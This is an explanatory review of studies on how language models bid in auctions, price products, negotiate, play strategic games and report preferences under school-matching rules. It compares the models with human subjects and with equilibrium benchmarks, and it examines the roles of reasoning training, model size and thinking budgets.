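*The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) attributes overbidding to how people estimate what an item is worth. Its human subjects overbid heavily when the uncertainty was about values, but their bids were consistent with equilibrium in a strategically equivalent auction where the uncertainty was about probabilities. Running both versions with a reasoning model would be a good test of whether it responds to a problem's structure or its wording.

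All five language models deviated further from the benchmark in the first-price version than in the second-price version, as people do. GPT-5-mini's deviation was the lowest in both, at 30.2% in the first-price version and 14.8% in the second-price version. GPT-4o's was 60.0% and 40.6%, and Llama's was 53.7% and 32.3%.

These percentages are not comparable with those for private values. The paper's main text describes the common-value benchmark as based on profit, but an appendix describes it as the deviation in bids divided by the spread of predicted bids rather than by their average. Under either description, GPT-5-mini's 30.2% does not mean that its error is 300 times its private-value error.

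Profits are clearer evidence, and Shah and colleagues report them for GPT-4o in auctions with four to seven bidders. The table shows them next to the average overstatement in the two highest signals, assuming noise of the same size.

| Bidders | Highest signal too high by | Second-highest too high by | Winner's profit, first-price | Winner's profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.0 | 4.0 | −2.54 | 1.30 |
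| 5 | 13.3 | 6.7 | −4.40 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 14.3 | 8.6 | −5.46 | −2.82 |
| 7 | 15.0 | 10.0 | −5.55 | −2.83 |

GPT-4o's winners lost much less than they would have by bidding their signals, but they still lost money in first-price auctions of every size. With seven bidders, no first-price winner made a profit. If the value came from the same range of 20 to 29, averaging 24.5, the average winner among seven paid about 30, more than the item could have been worth. People show the same pattern. In the Kagel and Levin experiments that inspired this test, average losses grew from $1.68 with four bidders to $3.68 with seven.

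It is harder to say whether GPT-5-mini suffers from the winner's curse. Bidders knew from the prompt that the value lay between 20 and 29. A signal of 35 is equally likely under every value in that range, so it carries no information about the value. The same is true of every signal from 9 to 40, and more than three quarters of the signals bidders receive fall within those limits. A careful bidder should therefore start from an estimate of 24.5 whether the signal is 15 or 35. Allowing for what winning implies about the value lowers the bid only a little. In the second-price auction with three bidders, the equilibrium bid is between 23 and about 24.3 for all these signals.

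Shah and colleagues note, in describing the usual experimental design, that the standard correction holds only for signals away from the ends of the range of possible values. In their auction, this correction would subtract 10 from the highest signal. But their range is 9 wide and the noise can reach 20 in either direction, so no signal is far enough from the ends. If their benchmark relies on the standard formulas, a model that reasoned correctly from the stated range would be marked as deviating from it.

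The paper does not report GPT-5-mini's profits in these auctions or whether its wrong bids were too high or too low. GPT-5-mini's 30.2% could reflect overbidding, sound reasoning that the benchmark penalises, or both, so the figure is weak evidence that reasoning models cannot handle the winner's curse. GPT-4o's losses are much stronger evidence that a model without reasoning training could not handle it.

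### Bidding against language models

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a study for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, set ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents against simulated human bidders in common-value auctions. Some of the simulated bidders followed the equilibrium strategy. Both model names cover versions with and without reasoning training, and the abstract does not specify which versions were used, so the results cannot show what that training changes.

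Both agents deviated systematically from equilibrium. When their estimates were high, they shaded their bids too little to avoid the winner's curse. They also adjusted too little for the chance that a low estimate was an underestimate. In both cases, the agents seem to have stayed too close to their own estimates. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues, a bidder with a signal of 5 would make the low-estimate mistake if it did not account for the item being worth at least 20.

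Feedback from earlier auctions made the winner's curse less severe. GPT-4o showed no comparable learning when Shah and colleagues had it repeat private-value auctions for 15 rounds. Its average deviation in first-price auctions was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five.

The two results may be compatible because the two mistakes look different in the record of past rounds. A bidder who overpays for a common-value item sees a loss, while one who bids too high in a first-price auction, but below its own value for the item, sees a small profit and has to work out that a lower bid would have done better on average.

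The same study found that equilibrium bidding may not be the best response to language models, particularly aggressive ones. Avery and Kagel's two-number game shows how this can happen. Suppose the rival always bids 1 more than its equilibrium amount, so it bids 5 instead of 4 when its number is 2. A bidder who sees 3 has an equilibrium bid of 6, which now wins whenever the rival's number is below 2.5. If the rival's number is 2.2, the bidder pays 5.4 for an item worth 5.2. A bid of 5 would do better because it wins only when the rival's number is below 2, which is exactly when the item is worth more than its price.

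Here, an aggressive rival raises the price and also makes winning suggest a lower value, because the bidder now wins only when the rival's number is even lower. Larger auctions and greater uncertainty about the value further weakened the case for equilibrium bidding, and the study concludes that organisers may need to look beyond designs that rely only on equilibrium predictions.

The convergence view's defence of the equilibrium bid depends on all rivals being capable, which would not be true in a market with one careful agent and several aggressive ones. GPT-5-mini played only against copies of itself, so its results don't show how it would adapt to such a market.

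### How much the comparison shows about reasoning training

Only the first-price auction required GPT-5-mini to work out how far below its value to bid, and with three bidders and uniformly distributed values, it could have reproduced the textbook answer from its training data. That data could also have included the experiment itself, because the researchers presented an early version at a workshop in 2023.

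Khaleti and colleagues tested small reasoning models on their bid menu, which no textbook formula covers. When the models answered wrongly, they tended to choose the largest bid. Reasoning training evidently does not guarantee good judgement in an auction where the winner pays its own bid.

GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o also differ in age, product tier and length of reasoning, so it is unclear how much of GPT-5-mini's advantage comes from reasoning training. The comparison between Llama and GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of scale either, because the two models come from different developers.

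GPT-4o's scores depend on its temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Its deviation in second-price auctions was 14.8% at the lowest temperature, 8.7% at the standard one and 12.9% at the highest. All three are far above GPT-5-mini's 0.2%, so the choice of temperature does not explain the gap between the two models in private-value auctions.

The gap in first-price common-value auctions is less certain. GPT-4o scored 60.0% at the standard temperature but 39.0% at the lowest, which is much closer to GPT-5-mini's 30.2%. GPT-5-mini's figure comes from only 30 observations, and the software it runs on ignores the temperature setting.

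The private-value samples are large enough to show that GPT-5-mini usually bids correctly, but too small to show that it almost always does. If 3% of its first-price bids were badly wrong, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no such bids in a sample of 87, assuming the bids are independent. A 3% failure rate would matter to an auctioneer handling thousands of bids a day.

The closest thing to a replication is *Engineering Simplicity*, by an overlapping team. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) retested second-price bidding by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and added Google's openly available Gemma 3 27B. All four bid below value on average, by between $0.50 and $5.30. In one of the tests by Shah and colleagues, however, Claude bid about $0.50 too much on average, so even the direction of a model's small errors can change between similar experiments.

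Zhu and colleagues also describe a panel of more capable models as already close to truthful play. This supports convergence in the mechanisms they study, but those are all strategy-proof and don't include first-price or common-value auctions. It is still unknown whether the frontier models of 2026 would do better than GPT-5-mini in those formats.

Other auctions have received even less attention. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) notes that nobody has published a comparison of language models and people in all-pay auctions, where losing bidders also pay their bids.

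### Why a better bidder can be a worse stand-in for people

Shah and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could stand in for human subjects when a designer chooses between auction formats. Their GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, against roughly $15,000 for a comparable study with people. A model used this way has to make mistakes where people do, so GPT-5-mini, which made almost none, is a poor substitute for human subjects.

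The researchers ranked the private-value formats by how far bidders deviated from theory, then used Kendall's tau to compare each model's ranking with the human one. Kendall's tau is the share of format pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. GPT-4o's ranking matched the human order on eight of ten pairs, for a score of 0.60. Claude and Gemini both scored 0.67 on the four formats for which they had enough bids.

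GPT-5-mini scored −0.33 over its three sealed-bid formats. Its smallest error was in the first-price auction, which people find hardest, but all three errors were below 1.4%, so their order means very little. Llama scored −1 because its errors, which were large, were in the reverse of the human order. A designer who picked a simulator for its accuracy would have chosen GPT-5-mini and learned almost nothing about which format confuses people.

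The same problem arises when a designer tests a better explanation of the rules. Describing a sealed-bid second-price auction as a simulated clock makes people bid more truthfully, and it cut GPT-4o's deviation from 11.8% to 6.2%. GPT-5-mini already had almost no error, so a test on that model could not have shown that the description helps.

Even the models that match the human ordering predict more detailed behaviour poorly. A designer who used GPT-4o or Gemini to forecast second-price revenue would expect too little, because both mostly underbid where people overbid. The summary of an earlier version of the study, *Learning from synthetic labs* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), described the models' behaviour as agreeing with the experimental literature across a variety of classic formats. The September 2026 version narrows the claim to agreement about which formats are harder and which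 way a design change moves behaviour.

In a simulated eBay-style market, GPT-4o agents could raise their maximum bids over ten periods. With a fixed closing time, the winner last raised its maximum in the final scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late bid changed the leader, this happened in 2 of 30. Researchers had seen the same contrast between eBay, which had a fixed closing time, and early Amazon auctions, which did not. A designer could learn from the simulation that extensions discourage last-minute bidding, but not how much they would discourage it among people.

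Language models also differ from people as sellers. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models and people set reserve prices, the lowest price a seller will accept, in second-price auctions. The models set lower reserves on average and earned more in total. They never set a reserve above 80, while some people chose 100, the maximum allowed. A platform that used these models to forecast how many items would go unsold would leave out the sellers with very high reserves, who are the least likely to sell.

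## Separating model size, reasoning training and thinking time

GPT-5-mini's lead over GPT-4o in private-value auctions could come from any of the differences between the two models. To learn which differences matter, researchers have to change one at a time. Thinking time is the easiest to change on its own and reasoning training is the hardest, so the evidence is good on thinking time, incomplete on model size and scarce on reasoning training.

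### Choosing from a menu of bids

The bid-menu experiment by Khaleti and colleagues is the best controlled. They ran six open reasoning models: the three sizes of Qwen3, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning, IBM's Granite-3.2-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

A menu for a bidder with a value of $100 might look like this.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected profit | Utility ratio |
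|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 30% | $12.00 | 0.73 |
| $70 | 55% | $16.50 | 1.00 |
| $80 | 75% | $15.00 | 0.91 |
| $85 | 82% | $12.30 | 0.75 |
| $90 | 90% | $9.00 | 0.55 |

The prompt includes the formula for expected profit, (value − bid) × chance of winning. A bid of $90 is the most likely to win, but its expected profit is only 55% of the best bid's, a utility ratio of 0.55.

Khaleti and colleagues took the eBay prices from auctions of Palm Pilots, Xbox consoles and Cartier watches, and held back 189 of those auctions for scoring. Each model faced 216 menus in three different orders, and so made 648 decisions at each thinking budget. An exact calculator scored 0.981, and random choice scored 0.711.

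| Model | No reasoning | 256 tokens | 768 tokens | Up to 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.916 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.763 | 0.775 | 0.907 | 0.980 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.916 | 0.980 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Llama | 0.775 | 0.758 | 0.950 | 0.978 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.829 | 0.956 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 0.740 | 0.749 | 0.897 | not tested |

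Thinking time accounted for almost all the difference in performance. The Qwen models did little better than chance with no reasoning tokens, but they nearly matched the calculator when they could use up to 4,096 reasoning tokens and stop early.

The gain was uneven. The first 256 tokens barely helped, and DeepSeek's model did slightly worse with them than with none. The models worked through the menu one option at a time. When not cut off, they typically needed 440 to 840 tokens to cover every option, depending on the model and menu length. When the Qwen and DeepSeek models finished the menu between 512 and 768 tokens, they answered correctly 84 to 89% of the time.

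Size had very little effect by comparison. Without reasoning, the largest Qwen model scored no better than the smallest, and the two tied when both had enough reasoning. The largest stopped after a median of 980 tokens, compared with 1,390 for the smallest, so extra size seems to have shortened the reasoning without changing the eventual answer. This did not save money, because each of the largest model's tokens cost more than three times as much to generate.

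Khaleti and colleagues found the same pattern on menus from AuctionNet, a simulated advertising market. With no reasoning, most of the models scored below random choice, and the largest Qwen model scored lowest. With up to 4,096 reasoning tokens, all three Qwen models again matched the calculator almost exactly.

### How a test can make a model look irrational

At 768 tokens, the models still missed some of the available profit. Khaleti and colleagues used a program to analyze the models' reasoning and identify the causes. By their main estimate, arithmetic errors in calculating profits accounted for at most 5% of the lost value in five of the six models, and 22% in Granite.

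For the Qwen models, the main cause was the token limit. In one case, Qwen3-4B had calculated option A's profit and correctly ranked it first when the limit cut the model off partway through option E. It then answered C, the highest bid on the menu. Without the forced stop, it finished E and chose A.

In a stranger error, a model completed the list, ranked the best bid first and then chose another. Khaleti and colleagues call this passing over the best option. On the menu above, for example, a model would write down profits of 12, 16.5, 15, 12.3 and 9, and then answer $90. This error appeared to cause 82% of Phi's lost value, 61% of Granite's and 48% of the DeepSeek model's, but only about a fifth of the Qwen models'.

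Phi's score depended heavily on how the researchers asked for its answer. These models normally write a marker between their thinking and their reply, but the original procedure asked for an option letter before the marker appeared. Phi's letter then matched the choice in its own reasoning only 57% of the time. When the researchers inserted the marker first, the match rate rose to 95%, and Phi closed 84% of the gap between its no-reasoning score and the calculator's, up from 42%.

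After this correction, passing over still accounted for 58% of Granite's lost value, so the model seems to have had a real problem using its own figures to choose.

The wrong answers also tended to be high bids. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models, 40 to 48% of wrong answers were the highest bid on the menu, compared with about 18% expected if the models had picked a wrong option at random. The options were in random order, so the position of the highest bid does not explain this. Phi showed a similar tendency once the researchers collected its answers properly, but Granite barely showed it.

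Khaleti and colleagues suggest that the models favor the option most likely to win, even at the expense of margin. A model that runs out of tokens while reasoning may also rely on the chance of winning because the menu lists it. When winners pay their own bids, wrong answers at 768 tokens cost bidders 7 to 17% of what the calculator's bids would have earned. Sellers gain from these mistakes, so a platform that earns more from higher bids has little reason to correct them.

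The token limit also saved little money relative to the profit at stake. Letting the Qwen and DeepSeek models finish cost about 0.5 to 1.1 cents per decision, while the best bid on a typical menu had an expected profit of $48.

Phi closes less than half of the gap when tested with 768 tokens and the original question, but 91% of it when it can think for up to 4,096 tokens and finish by itself. A researcher who ran only the first test would have underestimated the model. GPT-5-mini's failure to complete a clock auction may be a similar case.

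The menu is too easy a test to settle some of the larger questions. The model doesn't need to predict its rivals, and the top score is easy to reach, so three equal scores of 0.980 don't show that size is irrelevant in harder auctions. All six models had also already learned to reason before answering. Switching off that reasoning doesn't show how an ordinary model would perform, because an ordinary model has learned to answer directly and might do better without thinking time than these six did.

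### Thinking settings in a market with hidden preferences

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much harder auction called Bazaar. One language model sells to 24 customers over about 80 rounds, competing with three rule-based sellers. In every round, each customer holds a sealed-bid auction in which each seller offers a version of a product at a price. The customer takes the offer whose value most exceeds its price. The model sees the winning offer, but not what the customer thought of the other offers.

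The score is the model's profit divided by the profit of an imaginary seller that knows every customer's preferences and every rival's offer in advance. Suppose a version of the product is worth $95 to a customer and costs the model $78 to supply, and the best rival offer would leave the customer $10 better off. The most the model can charge and still win the sale is about $85, for a profit of $7. It would earn $4 if it charged $82, and nothing if it charged $87, because it would lose the sale. No real seller has this information, so a score of 0.32 does not mean the model earned only a third of what a rational seller would have earned.

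The table shows how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored with different thinking settings. Except where noted, each score is an average over ten runs.

| Model | Thinking | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | off | high | 0.295 ± 0.049 |
| Opus 4.6 | on | medium | 0.274 ± 0.040 |
| Opus 4.6 | on | high | 0.287 (three runs) |
| Opus 4.6 | on | extra high | 0.321 ± 0.044 |
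| GPT-5.4 | no separate switch | none | 0.025 ± 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | no separate switch | medium | 0.089 ± 0.036 |
| GPT-5.4 | no separate switch | high | 0.225 ± 0.025 |

The figures do not support the claim in Ahmed and colleagues' introduction that Opus 4.6 with thinking at extra-high effort is substantially better than Opus 4.6 without thinking. The two scores differ by 0.026. If the reported margins are standard errors, as the paper calls them, the standard error of that difference is about 0.066. If the margins instead describe the spread between runs, the averages are more precise, but the difference is still only about 1.25 standard errors. The paper's statistical tests also place the two versions in the same tier for profit.

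The comparison also changes two settings at once, because the version with thinking ran at extra-high effort and the version without it ran at high effort. At high effort, the model scored 0.287 with thinking and 0.295 without, although the first figure comes from only three runs. These results provide no good evidence that turning thinking on helped Opus 4.6.

One possible reason is that the model reasoned in writing whether thinking was on or off. Bazaar's software required it to give its reasoning, its beliefs about each customer and its strategy in every round. But GPT-5.4 had to fill in the same fields, and its profit still rose from $266 with no reasoning effort to $1,936 with high effort, an increase far too large to be noise.

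Extra reasoning effort also changed the mistakes GPT-5.4 made. With no reasoning effort, 72% of its shortfall came from losing sales that the all-knowing seller would have won. At high effort, that share fell to 24%, while the profit it gave up by charging too little rose from $3,054 to $5,058. It now won often but kept too little profit when it won, like the bidders that chose the highest option on the menu. Some of this underpricing is sensible, since a seller that cannot see rival prices has to leave room for error.

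Thinking harder did not guarantee that a model would revise its beliefs. Between rounds 31 and 40, Ahmed and colleagues changed what half of the customers wanted without announcing it. Opus 4.6 later won these customers about 12 percentage points less often than before the change, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered fully. The models' notes show that they noticed the losses within a few rounds. Models that failed to recover settled on a single new explanation and kept adjusting their offers based on it.

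Newer models did not reliably do better either. With thinking off, Opus 4.7 scored 0.100, about a third of its predecessor's score. In their basic versions, six of the eleven language models earned less than Thompson sampling, a simple statistical rule that learns from wins and losses.

### Product tiers in supply-chain bargaining

For larger commercial models, researchers can often compare only product tiers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses three tiers from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. It studies bargaining between one buyer and one seller, which tests some of the same skills as an auction but involves no competition between bidders.

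The buyer knows whether demand for a product is high or low, but the seller does not. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Efficiency is the profit the two sides make together as a share of the most they could have made. In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

| Tier | Efficiency | Rounds | Efficiency after the cost of delay | Deals that lose one side money |
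|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |

Stronger models made better deals but took longer to reach them. In equilibrium, the parties would agree in 1.25 rounds on average. When Liang and Xu reduced the value of later agreements by the discount factors in the prompt, the flagship models' advantage disappeared, and all three model tiers fell far short of the 96.4% that equilibrium play would achieve.

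A small error in calculation can lead a buyer into a loss-making deal. Suppose demand averages 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and each unit sells for $60. A buyer that orders 40 units will sometimes have stock left over, so it can expect to sell about 36 and take in roughly $2,160. If it multiplies 40 by $60 instead, it will estimate its revenue at $2,400. It might then agree to pay $2,300 and lose about $140 on average. In 79% of the loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue.

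The gap between the tiers comes largely from two baseline models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, the only two of the nine models without reasoning ability. They achieved 84.6% and 89.8% efficiency. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, which is also in the baseline group but can reason, achieved 98.7%, as much as some flagships. It made loss-making deals only 2.9% of the time, compared with 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B.

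Either reasoning training or model age could explain the difference, because those two models are also the oldest in the study. Liang and Xu acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations.

Two of their smaller experiments come closer to changing one thing at a time. More reasoning effort led GPT-5.2 to reach agreements sooner, but did not significantly change how the two sides shared the profit or how efficient the outcomes were before counting losses from delay. Larger Qwen3 models were steadily more reliable at avoiding bad deals, but their speed followed no consistent pattern. The Qwen3 results are better evidence for an effect of size than the bid menu results, because this task leaves more room for small models to fail.

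More thinking shortened negotiations in the effort experiment, which also suggests that the flagships' extra rounds do not come from thinking more about each move. Some of those rounds seem to come from holding out for a better price. When GPT-5.2 negotiated with the weaker GPT-5-mini, it held out longer as the seller and earned $931 on average, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 in the same role.

Stronger models had a less reliable advantage against other developers' models. Among the flagships, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the profit when it sold to GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro, and Gemini kept 47.9% when it sold to the other two. When tiers are compared across several developers, differences in bargaining style can easily be mistaken for differences in ability.

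### Whether larger models reason more deeply about others

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between model size and strategic depth. They had 22 models play 13 small games 30 times each, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma, coordination games and games with hidden information. For each model and game, they estimated the average number of level-k steps that best fit the model's choices, allowing for some randomness.

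The reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, led most of the games. Model size was a poor predictor of estimated depth. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-3.1 had a higher estimated depth than the 405-billion-parameter version in 8 of the 13 games.

In the basic version of the prisoner's dilemma type of game, a Granite model with 3 billion parameters had an estimated depth of 3.9, and o1 had 0.14. This does not mean that small models think more deeply, because the method assumes that players care only about their own payoffs. A small model that chooses the selfish action out of habit can therefore get a high estimate, and a strong model that cooperates on purpose can get a low one. The results table also has no margins of error. The study gives good reason to doubt that size alone produces strategic skill, but it is weak evidence that size makes no difference.

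Prompting a model to reason step by step, without changing its training, had inconsistent effects. In the basic competitive game, it raised Claude 3 Opus's estimated depth from 1.1 to 4.3 and lowered GPT-4o's from 1.5 to 0.5. Jia and colleagues conclude that the technique tends to help when a model's initial depth is low. But a model that scores low by chance would tend to score higher on a second test even without the prompt, so the prompt may not explain all of that pattern.

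### The missing before-and-after comparison

None of these studies compares one base model before and after reasoning training in an auction or a matching task. The nearest substitute is a comparison of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 in other games. DeepSeek developed both from the same base model, but V3 also had further training of its own, so it is not simply R1 before reasoning training. Jia and colleagues estimated that R1 was ahead of V3 in 10 of 13 games. In some games, prompting V3 to reason nearly closed the gap. In the basic coordination game, the prompt raised V3's depth from 0.2 to 3.3, close to R1's 3.6. In the games that required beliefs about an opponent's hidden type, the same prompt made V3 slightly worse, and R1 remained far ahead.

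Their study also includes Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Training the model to imitate R1's reasoning raised its estimated depth in all three games with hidden information but lowered it in all three competitive games. Distillation differs from reinforcement learning, but its effect also varied by type of game.

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, had the same two DeepSeek models judge 121 two-player board games without playing them. The games come from an experiment on human reasoning in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They are variants of tic-tac-toe, and most are new. In one, a player who gets three in a row on a five-by-five board loses.

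The models read the rules and estimated how likely each result was. From these estimates, the researchers calculated the first player's expected payoff, which ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They could estimate the payoff under optimal play for 78 of the games. The table shows how much of the variation in these optimal-play payoffs each set of estimates explained, where 1 is a perfect score, and the average error of the estimates.

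| Source of the estimates | Method | Variation explained | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | direct answer | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 | prompted reasoning | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | direct answer | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | prompted reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning model | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| o1 | reasoning model | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| o3 | reasoning model | 0.71 | 0.27 |
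| GPT-5 | reasoning model | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| People | read the rules only | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Simulated random players | played the games | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The OpenAI rows suggest that reasoning training helps a lot, but they don't isolate its effect. Other things also changed in the more than two years between GPT-4 and GPT-5. And because o1, o3 and GPT-5 are all reasoning models, the improvement among them must come from differences between them, such as better or longer reasoning training, a stronger base model or both.

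The two DeepSeek models differed less. R1 explained 0.43 of the variation and V3 with prompted reasoning explained 0.40, a difference well within the margins of error, and R1's average error was slightly larger. On this task, reasoning training seems to have added little to what V3 could do when asked to think in steps. Both models were about as accurate as a forecast from random play.

Together with R1's lead in the games of hidden information, this leaves the effect of reasoning training uncertain, and it may well depend on the task. Researchers could settle the question for auctions by testing a base model and the same model after reasoning training, each with a small and a large thinking budget. If the trained model did better only with the large budget, the training would have improved its use of thinking time. If it did better with both, the training would also have improved its immediate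 judgement. If the base model caught up when given the same number of tokens, most of the apparent benefit of training would come from extra computation.

### Recall or computation

The same experiment would help to show whether a model that bids correctly in the first-price auction remembers the textbook answer or works it out. A designer can rely on the model in more situations if it works out the answer.

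On the bid menu, the models had no textbook answer to recall, and their scores stayed near chance until they had enough tokens to work through the options. Small reasoning models can evidently do short, explicit calculations like this. That supports the convergence view for auctions in which the agent receives a reliable forecast.

A long chain of reasoning doesn't prove that a model calculated its answer, though. The model can spend its first few sentences recalling the formula and the rest applying it. Collins and colleagues found that R1 simulated play in only some cases when reasoning about the unfamiliar board games. More often it compared the game with others or tried to calculate the payoff mathematically. Comparing a game with a known one relies partly on recall, and it can mislead when a small rule change reverses the result, such as making three in a row lose.

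People appear to approach the same games differently. In the human experiment, a cognitive model that simulates about six quick games, looking only one move ahead, accounted for almost all the predictable variation in people's estimates. This method doesn't rely on remembering a solved game, so it can handle unfamiliar rules, but it is less accurate than a deep search.

In Bazaar, Ahmed and colleagues removed another source of recall by calling the product's attributes A, B and C, so that a model could not draw on what it knew about features such as phone storage or screen size. The model has to infer what customers want from a record of wins and losses, so memory and arithmetic are not enough. Strong models' scores vary widely, which suggests that they still differ in this kind of inference even though they no longer differ in simple calculation.

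To distinguish recall from computation, a researcher could vary the thinking budget in the two versions of the first-price auction described earlier, where the best bid for a bidder with a value of 30 is 20 if values are uniform and 24 if high values are more common. A model that relies on memory should bid 20 in the familiar uniform version with almost no thinking, and might bid 20 in the other version however long it thinks. A model that calculates should do poorly in both with no thinking time and bid correctly in both once it has enough. A model might also start from the remembered answer of 20 in the second version and correct it to 24 after a few hundred tokens. It would then be accurate on unfamiliar auctions only if its operator allowed enough tokens for the correction.

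## Matching: truthful reporting, and misreporting where it pays

In matching, the incentive to tell the truth depends not on a payment rule but on how the system works through the ranked lists.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested how two language models respond to this incentive. The models almost always reported their true preferences under the simplest strategy-proof rule and often misreported them under the Boston mechanism, where misreporting can get a participant a better match. Game theory predicts both results, but the models also misreported under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, so misreporting can't improve a participant's match.

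### One market under two rules

Three students want places at three schools with one seat each. Students 1 and 2 rank the schools A, B, C, and student 3 ranks them B, A, C. School A gives priority to student 2, then 1, then 3. School B's order is 1, 3, 2. School C's order doesn't affect the results.

The Boston mechanism, named after the city whose public schools used it, makes every acceptance final. If all three students are truthful, it runs as follows.

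1. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, and student 3 applies to B. A takes student 2 and B takes student 3, both permanently.
2. Student 1 applies to B, which is now full.
3. Student 1 applies to C and gets the seat.

Student 1 had the highest priority at B but applied there too late. By listing B first, student 1 would apply to B in the first round, beat student 3 and get their second choice instead of their last. Student 3 would end up at C.

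Deferred acceptance handles the same lists with provisional acceptances.

1. Students 1 and 2 apply to A, and student 3 applies to B. A holds student 2 and B holds student 3.
2. Student 1 applies to B. B prefers student 1, so it releases student 3.
3. Student 3 applies to A, which keeps student 2, and then to C.

Student 1 now gets B by telling the truth. Applying to A first did no harm, because B could still replace a student it had tentatively accepted. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students because applying to a popular school first never hurts their chances at the next one.

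The result is also stable, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have. The truthful Boston result isn't stable, because student 1 and school B would both rather be together, but student 1's lie makes the outcome stable. *A Note on the Strategic Vulnerability of the Boston Mechanism* (Ortega, 2025) builds on the more general finding that when students know all the preferences and priorities, the equilibrium outcomes of the Boston mechanism are exactly the stable matchings.

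Stable matchings can place students at schools they rank low. Ortega considers large markets with random preferences and as many seats as students. If everyone reports truthfully under Boston, the number of students who get their first choice equals the number of schools that receive a first-round application. With n students, a school receives no first-round application with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 37%, so about 63% of students get their first choice. In equilibrium, that share falls towards zero as the market grows. With 1,000 students, the average student gets their seventh choice under truth-telling and their 145th in the worst equilibrium.

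A school authority might not notice the change, because it sees only the lists that students submit. In the three-student market, two students get their stated first choice whether or not student 1 lies. After the lie, only student 2 gets their true first choice.

### Rules that let students trade places

Suppose student 3 moves from the bottom of A's priority list to the top, making A's order 3, 2, 1. Under deferred acceptance, A first rejects student 1 in favor of student 2. Student 1 then takes B from student 3, who takes A from student 2. Student 1 ends up with B but prefers A, while student 3 has A but prefers B. Both would gain by swapping, and student 2 would still have C.

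Top trading cycles makes such swaps. Each student points to their favourite remaining school, and each school points to its highest-priority remaining student. Whenever the pointers form a cycle, the students in it take the schools they point to and leave. Here, student 1 points to A, A points to student 3, student 3 points to B, and B points to student 1. Students 1 and 3 get their first choices. The result isn't stable, because student 2 has higher priority at A than student 1.

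Truth-telling is safe under this rule because B keeps pointing to student 1 until student 1 leaves the market, so student 1 can ask for A without risking the loss of B.

Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance also produces this swap. It first runs deferred acceptance and looks for students who held a seat, kept someone else out of it, and then lost it. Student 2 did this at A. The rule removes A from student 2's list and runs deferred acceptance again, which gives A to student 1 and B to student 3. The rule isn't strategy-proof, although a student who doesn't know the others' preferences can't be certain that a lie will help.

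Random serial dictatorship is much simpler. The system puts the students in a random order, and each in turn gets the remaining school they ranked highest. A student can't get a better school by lying about their preferences, and may get a worse one.

### How truthful the models were

Hoshino and colleagues registered their hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five agents on each side. The agents on one side submitted ranked lists, and those on the other had fixed priorities and one place each. The study used five sets of preferences, called profiles, and three stories: a labour market, high-school admissions and nursery places. They ran every combination 100 times.

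Every agent could see all the preferences and priorities. Hoshino and colleagues chose this as the hardest test of the rules, because full information makes a profitable lie easiest to find. Full information also removes the uncertainty that discourages lying under the efficiency-adjusted rule. The prompts explained each procedure without naming it or mentioning any dominant strategy.

The table shows how often agents submitted exactly their true list. The human figures come from earlier experiments, as Hoshino and colleagues summarise them.

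| Rule | Strategy-proof? | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Gemini mostly 70–90%; GPT-5.2 usually more truthful than under the efficiency-adjusted rule | 56–96% |
| Boston | No | much lower than under the other rules | frequent misreporting |

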